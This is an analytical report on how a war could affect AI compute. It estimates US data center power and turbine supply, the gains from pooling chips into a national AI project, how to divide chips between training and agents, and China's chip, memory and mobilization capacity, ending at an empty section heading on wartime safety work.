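Getting power is the slowest step by far. A new gas turbine in the United States now takes about six years on average to arrive, according to a Wood Mackenzie analyst interviewed by Reuters (cited in Bot Mutiny, *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units*, 2026). Customers worldwide had 110 gigawatts of turbines on order at the end of 2025, while factories can make 60 to 70 gigawatts a year (EconoTimes, *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity*, 2026).

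That would be less than two years of work if buyers could go to any factory with a free slot, but GE Vernova, the largest American maker, has a much longer queue. In mid-2026 it had orders and reservations for 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). At its production goal of 20 gigawatts a year, that backlog would take almost six years to build.

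GE Vernova has been careful about expanding. In late 2025 its chief executive, Scott Strazik, saw no reason yet to go beyond 20 gigawatts, according to Utility Dive. The company later planned for 24 gigawatts a year by 2028, according to Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog*. Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are also expanding, and the Italian maker Ansaldo has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). A government could speed up expansion by promising to buy whatever the factories make, but most of the extra turbines would come after the first year or two of a war.

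Data center developers put turbines made from airliner engines on trailers because a grid connection takes years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion*. Sites in Texas use modified jet engines of 48 megawatts each, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Air power* (2026). Other developers buy used turbines for about $1.5 million to $1.7 million per megawatt, compared with $2 million to $2.5 million for new ones.

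These methods work best for the first few companies that try them. xAI found an empty factory, spare turbines and a disused power plant, but all three are in limited supply. The high price of used turbines suggests that buyers have already taken much of the spare supply. One very fast site is therefore weak evidence that a government could build fifty of them at the same speed.

Electricians are scarce too. Giga Energy, which sells prefabricated data center units, says its method needs 30 to 40 electricians on site for three to four months, compared with 400 to 500 for a traditional build. The company benefits from making this comparison look favorable, and some of the saved work moves to its factory. Still, prefabrication would help in a war, because factory workers can learn to wire one standard unit faster than they can become electricians.

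### What a wartime government could change

Waiving permits would help xAI less than slower companies, since xAI already builds before permit disputes are settled. It could help a lot with power lines, which cross many properties, and with sites where residents have blocked construction. Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI plans to use a former car plant there that already has a substation, the equipment that connects a large user to the grid. Closed factories like this would be the best places for a government to start.

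Officials would have plenty of sites to choose from. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that companies have announced more than 350 data center campuses of over 100 megawatts since early 2021. Officials could pick the ones nearest to completion and use the Defense Production Act to give them priority for turbines and transformers.

But AI companies can already outbid most other buyers, so priority orders would help them less than one might expect. A gigawatt of new turbines costs $2 billion to $2.5 billion, while a gigawatt of Colossus 2 costs about $38 billion, mostly for chips. Paying double for turbines would therefore raise the cost of the site by only about 6 percent. An AI company would still struggle to get a delivery slot that a power company refused to sell.

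The fastest way to get more electricity for data centers would be to divert it from other users. The United States uses about 490 gigawatts on average, so diverting 1 percent of that would supply about 5 gigawatts without any new turbines. But the power would have to come from places where power lines could carry it to a data center.

Backup generators could cover some of the hours when the grid is short of power. The engine maker Cummins has sold data centers more than 39 gigawatts of generators, according to TechSpot, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has talked about using backup units to support the grid. Grid upgrades are cheap but slower. PBS News' *Energy Department will spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more electricity* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the department announced the money for 31 projects, which it expects to add more than 23 gigawatts.

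### What else would need the same things

A war would create other urgent buyers. Arms factories need transformers, switchgear and electricians to expand. If sabotage or cyberattacks damaged the grid, utilities would need the same transformers to restore power to cities, and a government would find it hard to give them to an AI company. Competition for jet engines would be even more direct, since an air force losing planes would want the engines, spare parts and mechanics.

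Data centers already compete with the oil and gas industry for engineers and turbines, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. One 9.2-gigawatt project in southern Ohio could need 24 to 30 large turbines. In a war, oil and gas companies would have a strong claim to the engineers and turbines, because the armed forces and allies need fuel.

Conscription could also take workers. If 450 electricians can wire 100 megawatts of data center capacity in a year, wiring 25 gigawatts a year would take more than 110,000, or about one in seven of the roughly 800,000 electricians in the United States. Even a small draft would slow construction if it took young electricians willing to move to remote sites, so the government would probably have to exempt them.

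Higher fuel prices should matter much less. If the price of natural gas rose by $5 per million British thermal units, a gigawatt of gas power would cost roughly $300 million to $450 million more a year to run, about 1 percent of what the data center cost to build. Credit is a bigger worry. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that capital spending at the five largest cloud companies is on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on borrowing. Lenders might not lend at reasonable rates early in a war. Federal loan guarantees could solve that problem if Congress were willing to risk hundreds of billions of dollars.

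### A wartime estimate

Chip sales give a rough estimate of how fast the United States is building AI data centers. Chip designers will probably sell about 30 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Each H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 needs about 0.85 kilowatts of IT power, and at that rate the year's chips would need about 26 gigawatts. If 72 percent of them go to the United States, they would need about 18 gigawatts there. Some chips don't yet have data center space, so American builders probably complete about 15 gigawatts of IT capacity a year, or about 20 gigawatts including cooling.

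The table gives estimates of how much power American data centers could add in the first two years of a war that leaves the American homeland mostly intact. In the first case, the government puts data centers ahead of nearly everything else. In the second, arms factories and grid repairs come first.

| New power, in gigawatts | Data centers first, year 1 | Data centers first, year 2 | Arms first, year 1 | Arms first, year 2 |
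|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing at the 2026 pace | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Turbines meant for power companies | 4 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Electricity from other users | 5 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Backup generators and grid upgrades | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 32 | 43 | 13 | 16 |
| IT power | 25 | 33 | 10 | 12 |

The top row assumes that other wartime needs would take half of the usual workers and equipment if arms came first. The turbine row assumes that American factories make 16 gigawatts of turbines a year and that data centers get a quarter of this in the first year and half in the second, on top of what they have already ordered. If arms come first, data centers get nothing extra in the first year and an eighth in the second. The electricity taken from other users is 1 percent of national consumption in the first year and another 2 percent in the second, or less than half a percent a year if arms come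 first. The last row divides the total by 1.3 to allow for cooling.

The arms-first case in the top row is the least certain. If data centers lost only a quarter of their usual workers and equipment to competition, the estimate would rise from 10 to about 14 gigawatts of IT power in the first year, close to the current pace. Priority over other users therefore matters more than any single construction shortcut.

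### Buildings without chips, and chips without buildings

If a war stopped Taiwan's chip plants, most of this construction would be wasted, though the backlog of uninstalled chips could still fill some of it. If that backlog has grown in proportion to sales since the end of 2025, it has risen from 4–8 million to 10–20 million H100-equivalents, and the American share would need 6 to 12 gigawatts of data center capacity. At the current pace, builders would finish that much in five to ten months.

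After that, there would be little left to install. Deliveries at a tenth of the late-2026 rate would come to about 4 million H100-equivalents a year, which need about 3 gigawatts. If 10 percent of America's installed chips failed each year, the failures would free up about as much power as the new chips needed. The country would then need hardly any new data halls, though old ones might need new cooling.

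A government in that position would do better to finish the sites that were nearly ready and send the remaining electricians and transformers to arms factories, damaged grids and the new fabs in Arizona. A few spare halls would still be useful in case an enemy hit an occupied one. But there would be little sense in building more before Taiwan's plants reopened. Even after a blackout, normal chip deliveries would resume only about seven months after the fabs restarted, and a fast builder starting when the fabs did could have the first new halls nearly ready by then.

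If Taiwan's chip plants survived and kept shipping, there would be a shortage of places to put the chips. The computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since 2024, and its power capacity every ten months. That suggests computing power per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year. If chip sales, measured in computing power, kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the electricity needed to run the chips sold each year would grow about 1.75-fold annually.

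The American share of new chips would then need about 32 gigawatts in the first year of the war and 56 in the second. If the government gave data centers priority, builders could supply 25 gigawatts and 33, so some chips would still sit unused, as they might have in peacetime. If arms production came first, builders could supply only 10 and 12, and more than two-thirds of the new chips would have no data center to run in. More turbines and transformers would then help American AI more than additional chips from Taiwan.

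## Pooling the AI chips a country already has

A government can pool its country's running AI chips into one project without building anything. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027 if it combined pooling with a large budget. That run would be about 10,000 times as large as the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

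### The 2025 estimate

Berg and Ho assume that the government starts the project, that companies' AI chips go into it, and that spending reaches the same share of GDP as in an earlier national program. The original Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion a year today. The Apollo moon program reached 0.8 percent, or about $244 billion.

They then extend the trend in Nvidia's sales to American companies and suppose that the project gets most of those chips. That comes to about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The size of the training run follows from a few steps:

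1. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 simple 8-bit operations a second.
2. In practice a training run gets about 40 percent of that, or 8 × 10^14.
3. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 7 × 10^21 operations.
4. Together, 27 million chips contribute about 1.9 × 10^29.

Berg and Ho put this about two years ahead of schedule, but the gain depends on how fast training runs would otherwise have grown. At fourfold a year from GPT-4, they would have reached 2 × 10^29 FLOP in late 2029, so the project would save almost two years. At fivefold a year, Epoch AI's current estimate for the largest language models, they would have reached it in late 2028, and the project would save only about one year.

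Berg and Ho attribute roughly a year of the gain to pooling chips alone. Putting the country's chips under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, even without extra money or power plants.

Berg and Ho's estimate of the electricity needed, 7.4 gigawatts, is almost certainly too low. They seem to have assumed that chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed use only 40 percent of their peak power, but chips waiting for data still draw a lot of electricity. Without that reduction, the total would be about 18.5 gigawatts. They also suggest requisitioning nearby power plants under the Defense Production Act, but the Act's authority to requisition lapsed in 1953. These mistakes would matter if a government tried to move all 27 million chips to one place, but they matter little for pooling, because chips already running have electricity where they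 are.

### The same argument in late 2026

Money would add much less now, because the world already spends nearly $1 trillion a year on AI, about four times what an Apollo-sized program would spend. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*, reports that Anthropic alone expects to commit to about $448 billion in spending before the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, which as a share of GDP is not far below the Manhattan Project. If $244 billion of government money bought a quarter more chips, it would bring growth forward by only about three months. Even that is optimistic, because high-bandwidth memory is scarce and much of the money would just raise prices.

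Pooling could still add a lot, because the leading companies use only part of the country's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the AI compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI published separate estimates of how much compute five companies had in December 2025. They range from about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI to 600,000 at xAI and add up to 6.1 million, or roughly 40 to 50 percent of the compute running worldwide. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are uncertain, because their parent companies also use chips for advertising and other work. DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

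The shares have probably risen since then. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which suggests about four times as much compute for each as a year earlier. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 5 million. Chip designers will have sold about 50 million by then, of which perhaps 30 to 40 million will be running. The two companies' combined share would therefore have grown from about a fifth to between 30 and 40 percent.

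If 72 percent of the running chips are in the United States, as Epoch AI's import data suggest, the American pool is 22 to 29 million H100-equivalents. The table compares several pools with OpenAI's compute. The last column assumes that a leading lab's compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year.

| What the government pools | Multiple of OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | Multiple, end of 2026 | Growth gained, end of 2026 |
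|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's chips | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5 months |
| Half of the AI compute running in the United States | 2.5–3.3 | 1.5–2.1 | 4–6 months |
| All of it | 5.0–6.6 | 3.1–4.1 | 10–12 months |

Consolidation could still bring advanced AI forward by up to a year, but only if the government takes every chip. The gain shrinks as the leading labs buy or rent more of the country's chips themselves, and would be zero if one lab already had them all.

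The project has become easier in one way since 2025. Berg and Ho warned that a war over Taiwan could stop Nvidia from supplying the chips, most of which the project still had to buy. The United States now has about as many chips running as they expected it to have at the end of 2027, so a blockade could no longer leave the project with too few chips for a run of that size.

### From a large pool to a large model

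The largest training run on record, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. By the arithmetic above, about 70,000 H100-equivalents could do that in 100 days. OpenAI had 24 times as many at the end of 2025. Companies now disclose little about their training, so one of them may well have done a much larger run in secret. Still, the total number of chips does not seem to have limited the leading labs.

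Labs use most of their chips for other things, such as serving customers and running experiments. Experiments took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Many are small-scale tests of a method, which researchers do before risking months of work on a large run. Berg and Ho call some of them "derisking runs" and think the need for them may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

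More chips can't remove this delay entirely, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Suppose each run can safely be ten times larger than the last, and each step takes six months, half for tests and half for training. Going from 5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^29 then takes three steps, or 18 months, no matter how many chips the project has. AI agents could shorten the testing, but a report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* in July 2026 argues that limits on parallel work could slow progress even after AI automates research.

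The pool would include Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, and Google's share is growing quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's partner Broadcom shipped Google chips (TPUs) equivalent to about 2 million Nvidia H100s, double the previous quarter's total (Epoch AI).

Engineers have to rewrite and retune training software to move it from Nvidia's chips to Google's. If one run used both, the faster chips would often wait for the slower ones. Adding up H100-equivalents hides this problem. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the unit compares only the peak number of 8-bit operations, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s. *Inference Performance Index* (Li, 2026) argues for also counting memory and the speed of links between chips, which matter a great deal when running a finished model.

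A national project could avoid most of the trouble by using each type of chip for a different task. Anthropic already rents chips from all three designers. The project might train models on Nvidia's chips and run agents on the others, but its largest training run could then use at most about two-thirds of the pool.

Colossus 2 holds only 5 to 7 percent of the American pool, so a training run that used much more of the pool would depend on the slow links between sites. Researchers can reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer between data exchanges, but this can make training less efficient, and nobody has publicly shown the method working on anything like 25 million chips.

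The project might not need to split its largest training run across distant sites. Colossus 2 alone could do a run of about 10^28 operations in 100 days, 20 times the largest on record. Experiments and agents can run at separate sites with little communication between them, so it would make sense to keep the big run at one site, or a few close together, and use the rest of the pool for everything else.

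### What customers would lose

A national project would have to take chips from someone who is already using them. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Emberson and Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the supply of chips to produce it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts growth at about tenfold a year for demand and three- to fourfold for supply. Big cloud companies were on course to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, still too little to meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

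The companies would also lose the income that pays for their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion in August 2026 (You and Bye 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*). Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, many without long contracts, so it would fall almost as soon as the service stopped. Even with $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, Anthropic lost $23.3 billion.

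The government could afford to replace this income, since $105 billion is about 0.3 percent of GDP, a smaller share than the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Customers' access to the models would be harder to replace. Arms makers, hospitals and software companies use the same models, and cutting them off could slow the war effort that the project was supposed to help.

A lab may also be unable to hand over all the chips that run its models. Microsoft and other cloud companies serve some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the labs may have no power to move those chips to research. The government would have to make agreements with the cloud companies as well, or use its allocation powers on them.

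### AI labor runs on the same chips

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Agents can do some of the work of scarce engineers and analysts. A government can redirect them far more quickly than it could redirect physicists in 1941, because it doesn't have to recruit them, move them to a secret town or get them draft deferments. Switching a thousand agents from advertising to aircraft maintenance might take an afternoon once the software and data are in place.

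But every agent uses some of a chip's memory and processing time while it works. A country can't use the same chip to train a new model and run agents at the same time, so its supply of AI labor depends on how it divides its chips between the two.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents at once using the best models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, compare this with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

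If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, those three years of shipments come to about 118 million H100-equivalents. One million H100-equivalents could then run between 250,000 and 1.4 million agents, which would work as many hours as about 1 to 6 million people. The same computing power could instead train a model with 7 × 10^27 operations over 100 days.

Hours are a poor measure of useful work, though. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff, and none met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Stewart reports that on another Epoch AI test, models could not yet automate AI research. Agents also spend much of their effort rereading. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and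 humans used 1.4 trillion, but many of the agents' tokens were text they had already seen, according to Downing (2026) in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*.

A government short of chips could get more AI labor by running routine jobs on models that need less compute. The chip shipments that could run 30 to 60 million agents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could run 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Better software would also help. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold (Li 2026, *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*). But much of the gain came from newer chips, which a blockade could cut off.

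### Dividing the chips in a war

Military and intelligence work would probably get chips first, because its results can matter within days. Agents could translate intercepted messages, search satellite images, plan supply routes and look for weaknesses in enemy software. Some of this takes very few chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which a freely available model built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Defending software would take more chips, since every important program has to be checked and repaired before an attacker finds a flaw in it. A million agents working nonstop would need 0.7 to 4 million H100-equivalents, or about 3 to 16 percent of an American pool of 25 million.

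Agents doing research and engineering would take longer to produce useful results. They could help adapt Nvidia's designs to Samsung's factories, move training software from one type of chip to another, or design drones. They would be most useful for work that is done on a computer and easy to check. A fab would still need three months to make a wafer, even if an agent suggested a better way to etch it.

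Training a new model would take longer to bring benefits than other uses of the pooled chips. Even a well-prepared project would need several months of tests, about three months of training and more time to make the model useful. A government that expected the war to end within a year would have little reason to start one, unless it wanted to be ahead of its rival afterward or feared that the rival was about to make a breakthrough.

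Two possible ways of dividing 25 million H100-equivalents are below. They are illustrations, because no government has published a plan like this.

| Use, in millions of H100-equivalents | War expected to last months | War expected to last years |
|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence work | 4 | 3 |
| Agents doing research and engineering | 6 | 6 |
| Experiments and training of new models | 2 | 9 |
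| Civilian customers | 13 | 7 |

If OpenAI still uses half of its chips for research, it has about 3.5 million for research. In the long war, the national project would have 2.6 times as many, equal to about eight months of growth. In the short war, the project would have about 40 percent fewer than OpenAI has now, and the other labs would have none for new models. In that case, the next general model would come later, even though the government controlled every AI chip in the country.

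## China's capacity to mobilize for AI

China has far fewer AI chips to pool than the United States. If about a tenth of the world's running AI chips are in China, as Epoch AI's import data suggest, the country will end 2026 with 3 to 4 million H100-equivalents, roughly half of what OpenAI alone uses. China's government has wider legal powers than the US government and plenty of electricity, so it could probably redirect its chips faster, but it would have much more trouble making new ones.

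### Chips and the memory they need

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and increasingly relies on SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, to manufacture them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia will produce about 23 million H100-equivalents, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent at the top of the uncertainty range.

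The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits Huawei more than anything else. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million memory stacks abroad before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei has therefore designed different chips to use whatever memory it can get.

| Ascend chip, 2026 | Source of memory | Estimated units | Could continue in a war? |
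|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | Yes |
| 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | Yes |
| 950DT | Smuggled | 80,000 | Probably not |
| 910C | Old Samsung stockpile and smuggled | 430,000 | No |

Huawei's 950 chip has about half the computing power of an H100. The 990,000 chips with Chinese memory therefore equal about 500,000 H100s, which is a reasonable guess for Huawei's output in the first year of a war. Three-quarters of the chips would have the slower memory, which suits processing a user's prompt better than generating the answer.

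Other estimates are similar or lower. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* cited people who expected up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, enough for about 800,000 chips because each chip contains two. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts Huawei at 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even on generous assumptions. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, needs the same SMIC wafers as Huawei to meet that target and also has to find memory.

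Beijing could get enough wafers to make more AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. Officials could also divert wafers from phone makers, but the extra processors would be unusable until manufacturers made memory for them. Production would also be slow. According to a JP Morgan estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three for similar processes at TSMC.

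The memory shortage should ease. CXMT, China's main memory maker, may raise its production of high-bandwidth memory from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 two years later. Epoch AI thinks Chinese high-bandwidth memory could let Huawei make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, only 1 percent of Nvidia's output. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory plants, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

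### Lithography machines

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones, largely from ASML, and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns. This is slow and ruins more chips. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

China has started to build its own advanced DUV machines (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). It plans to make about five a year, while ASML makes 130 (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). The toolmaker SMEE claims that more than 90 percent of the key components in its chipmaking systems are Chinese (DIGITIMES, 2026, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*). That would help in a blockade, but losing the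 remaining imported components could reduce wafer output by much more than a tenth.

Extreme ultraviolet machines are much further off. A Chinese prototype has not yet made a chip. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that one start-up has shown a 15-watt light source, compared with hundreds of watts in ASML's machines, and that the source is three to five years from mass production. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions of the most advanced machines until after 2030.

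### Electricity and data centers

China used about 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of nearly 1,200 gigawatts and 2.4 times as much as the United States. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) ranks China ahead of the United States and its allies in energy and raw materials but behind them in chips and cloud computing.

China needs the extra electricity because Huawei's chips use a lot of it. The company's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with 0.85 at xAI's Colossus 2. The site has less than a tenth of Colossus 2's computing power, and Epoch AI expects it to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

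Even at Horinger's rate, a full year of Huawei's output needs only about 2.4 gigawatts including cooling, or 0.2 percent of China's electricity. If China somehow had 25 million H100-equivalents in such chips, about as many as the United States has, they would need about 68 gigawatts. China's electricity consumption has recently grown by almost that much every year. Chinese builders would therefore be limited mainly by the supply of chips, whereas American builders might have to take turbines from power companies to run theirs.

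### What Beijing can order

The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 gives Chinese officials powers that American presidents either lost in 1953 or never had.

| Question | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start? | The president, without a declared war | The legislature's standing committee; in an emergency the cabinet and the Central Military Commission can act first |
| Can the state redirect production? | Yes, for goods a company already sells | Yes, and it can order companies to switch to military goods |
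| Can it take over a data center? | Probably only with a new law | Yes, local governments can requisition private property and pay compensation |
| Can it compel workers? | Not without a new draft law | It can assign men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to duties that support the armed forces |
| Can a company resist? | It can sue, and sometimes wins | It has little chance in court |

Two other laws help the Chinese government gather information. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires citizens and organizations to assist intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to hand over data when security agencies ask for it in a national security case, and bars them from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval. A Chinese survey of who owns which chips should therefore take less than the three months that the American reporting order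 of 2023 allowed.

Chinese officials can often get companies to comply without invoking a formal law. The Communist Party has committees inside large companies, and state investors hold 1 percent stakes in units of ByteDance and Alibaba that give them a say in how those units are run. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to start. Reassigning the big technology companies' chips would probably take a few weeks, compared with one to three months under American contracts. Engineers would still need time to move software between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's.

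The Chinese government already limits some AI workers' travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Neither report describes a ban on the whole profession, but in a war the government could impose one under ordinary exit rules, which let it stop anyone whose departure might harm national security.

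It is uncertain how well all this would work, because China has never ordered a general mobilization under the 2010 law. Compulsion also cannot fix technical problems. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

### What a war would cut off

**Chips.** About a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025 was probably smuggled. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Those chips would keep running during a war, but most new smuggling and any legal sales would stop. Without a war, legal sales could greatly increase China's computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more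 computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

**Rented computing.** Chinese companies also rent American chips in other countries, mostly in Southeast Asia. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for much of this. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that in 2027 the United States will have 7 times as much computing power as Chinese firms can use if Washington permits regulated rental, and 12 times as much if it strictly enforces its controls on rental, smuggling and exports. The difference implies that strict enforcement would deprive Chinese firms of about two-fifths of the computing power they would have under regulated rental. War would have a similar effect and would end any negotiation over licenses.

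**Tools, parts and materials.** ASML and the Japanese toolmakers would presumably stop servicing their machines in China. Production would decline gradually as parts wore out, and nobody outside the fabs knows how many spares SMIC holds. China could retaliate, because it supplies more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials and has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires (Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*).

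China imports most of its oil, largely by sea, so a naval blockade would hurt its transport and armed forces. It would have little effect on the electricity supply to data centers, because more than half of China's electricity comes from coal, most of it mined domestically, and nearly all the rest comes from hydropower, nuclear, wind and solar.

**American models.** Some Chinese developers are accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a war, American companies would block Chinese users much more aggressively, though developers would keep the outputs they had already collected. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a common view that the American lead over China is a matter of months. If distillation explains much of why the gap is that small, the lead would grow once distillation stopped, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

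### Who would gain?

In the online discussion *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a commenter argues that AI forecasts should allow for China reaching about the same computing power as the United States by cutting off the American supply of Taiwanese chips. Growth figures partly support this. At late-2026 rates, the United States receives about 29 million H100-equivalents a year, over 30 times Huawei's output. If a war stopped 90 percent of American supply and left Huawei producing 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, the ratio would fall to about six to one.

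The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* tentatively offers the opposing view that the United States could keep much of its lead because China relies on foreign chips too. Epoch AI estimates that China's whole economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply shock as America's. The United States would also keep its sevenfold lead in installed chips.

The table combines both views in one calculation. It starts at the end of 2026 with 25 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 3.5 million in China, and assumes that 10 percent of chips fail each year. Without rebuilding, American companies get 3 million new H100-equivalents a year. With rebuilding, they get 72 percent of the deliveries in the best case for replacing TSMC's plants, or about 3, 7, 17 and 33 million in the years 2027 to 2030. China gets 500,000 a year on its slow path, and 0.7, 1.5, 5 and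 15 million on its fast path. The 15 million is in the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei in 2030.

| American supply | Chinese supply | US stock as a multiple of China's, end of 2028 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rebuilt | Slow | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Not rebuilt | Fast | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Rebuilt | Slow | 7.9 | 18 |
| Rebuilt | Fast | 6.0 | 3.1 |
| Not rebuilt | Plants destroyed | 9.2 | 12 |
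| Plants destroyed | Plants destroyed | 7.1 | 7.1 |

For the first two years of a war, each country's AI computing power would depend almost entirely on the chips it had already installed, and the United States would keep five to nine times as much as China. The loss of Taiwan could erase that lead only in a longer war, and only if the United States and its allies failed to rebuild chip production and China's memory production also grew rapidly.

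That second condition looks doubtful in wartime. Epoch AI's optimistic figure depends on a huge expansion of Chinese memory plants, which would be much harder without foreign tools. But Epoch AI also assumes that only 30 percent of memory wafers go to high-bandwidth memory, and a mobilized government could take a larger share from phones and computers. A war in 2029 would be more favorable to China than one in 2027, because more of the plants and tools would already be in place. Even in peacetime, Rhodium Group's forecast for 2030 under strict controls ranges from 5 to 17 times depending on how quickly China expands its chip production, so this uncertainty is about as large as any the war adds.

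China might still be able to train a frontier model despite a seven-to-one lead against it. By the arithmetic used for Grok 4, China's 3.5 million H100-equivalents are, on paper, 50 times what that run needed. The shortage would limit experiments, AI agents and service to Chinese companies more than it would limit training.

Attacks on Chinese chip plants would change the long-run result most. The forum post says it would be hard to stop these plants without bombing them, and its author doesn't know whether the United States could do that without starting a nuclear war. The United States could hit China's plants with conventional missiles and aircraft far more easily than China could hit Arizona's. SMIC's most advanced fabs are in Shanghai, about 800 kilometers from American bases on Okinawa, while TSMC's Arizona fabs are across the Pacific. If China lost its plants but managed to disable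 Arizona's too, neither country would be making advanced chips, and the ratio would stay near seven until one side began destroying the other's data centers.

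## Safety work in wartime: the atomic bomb project and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

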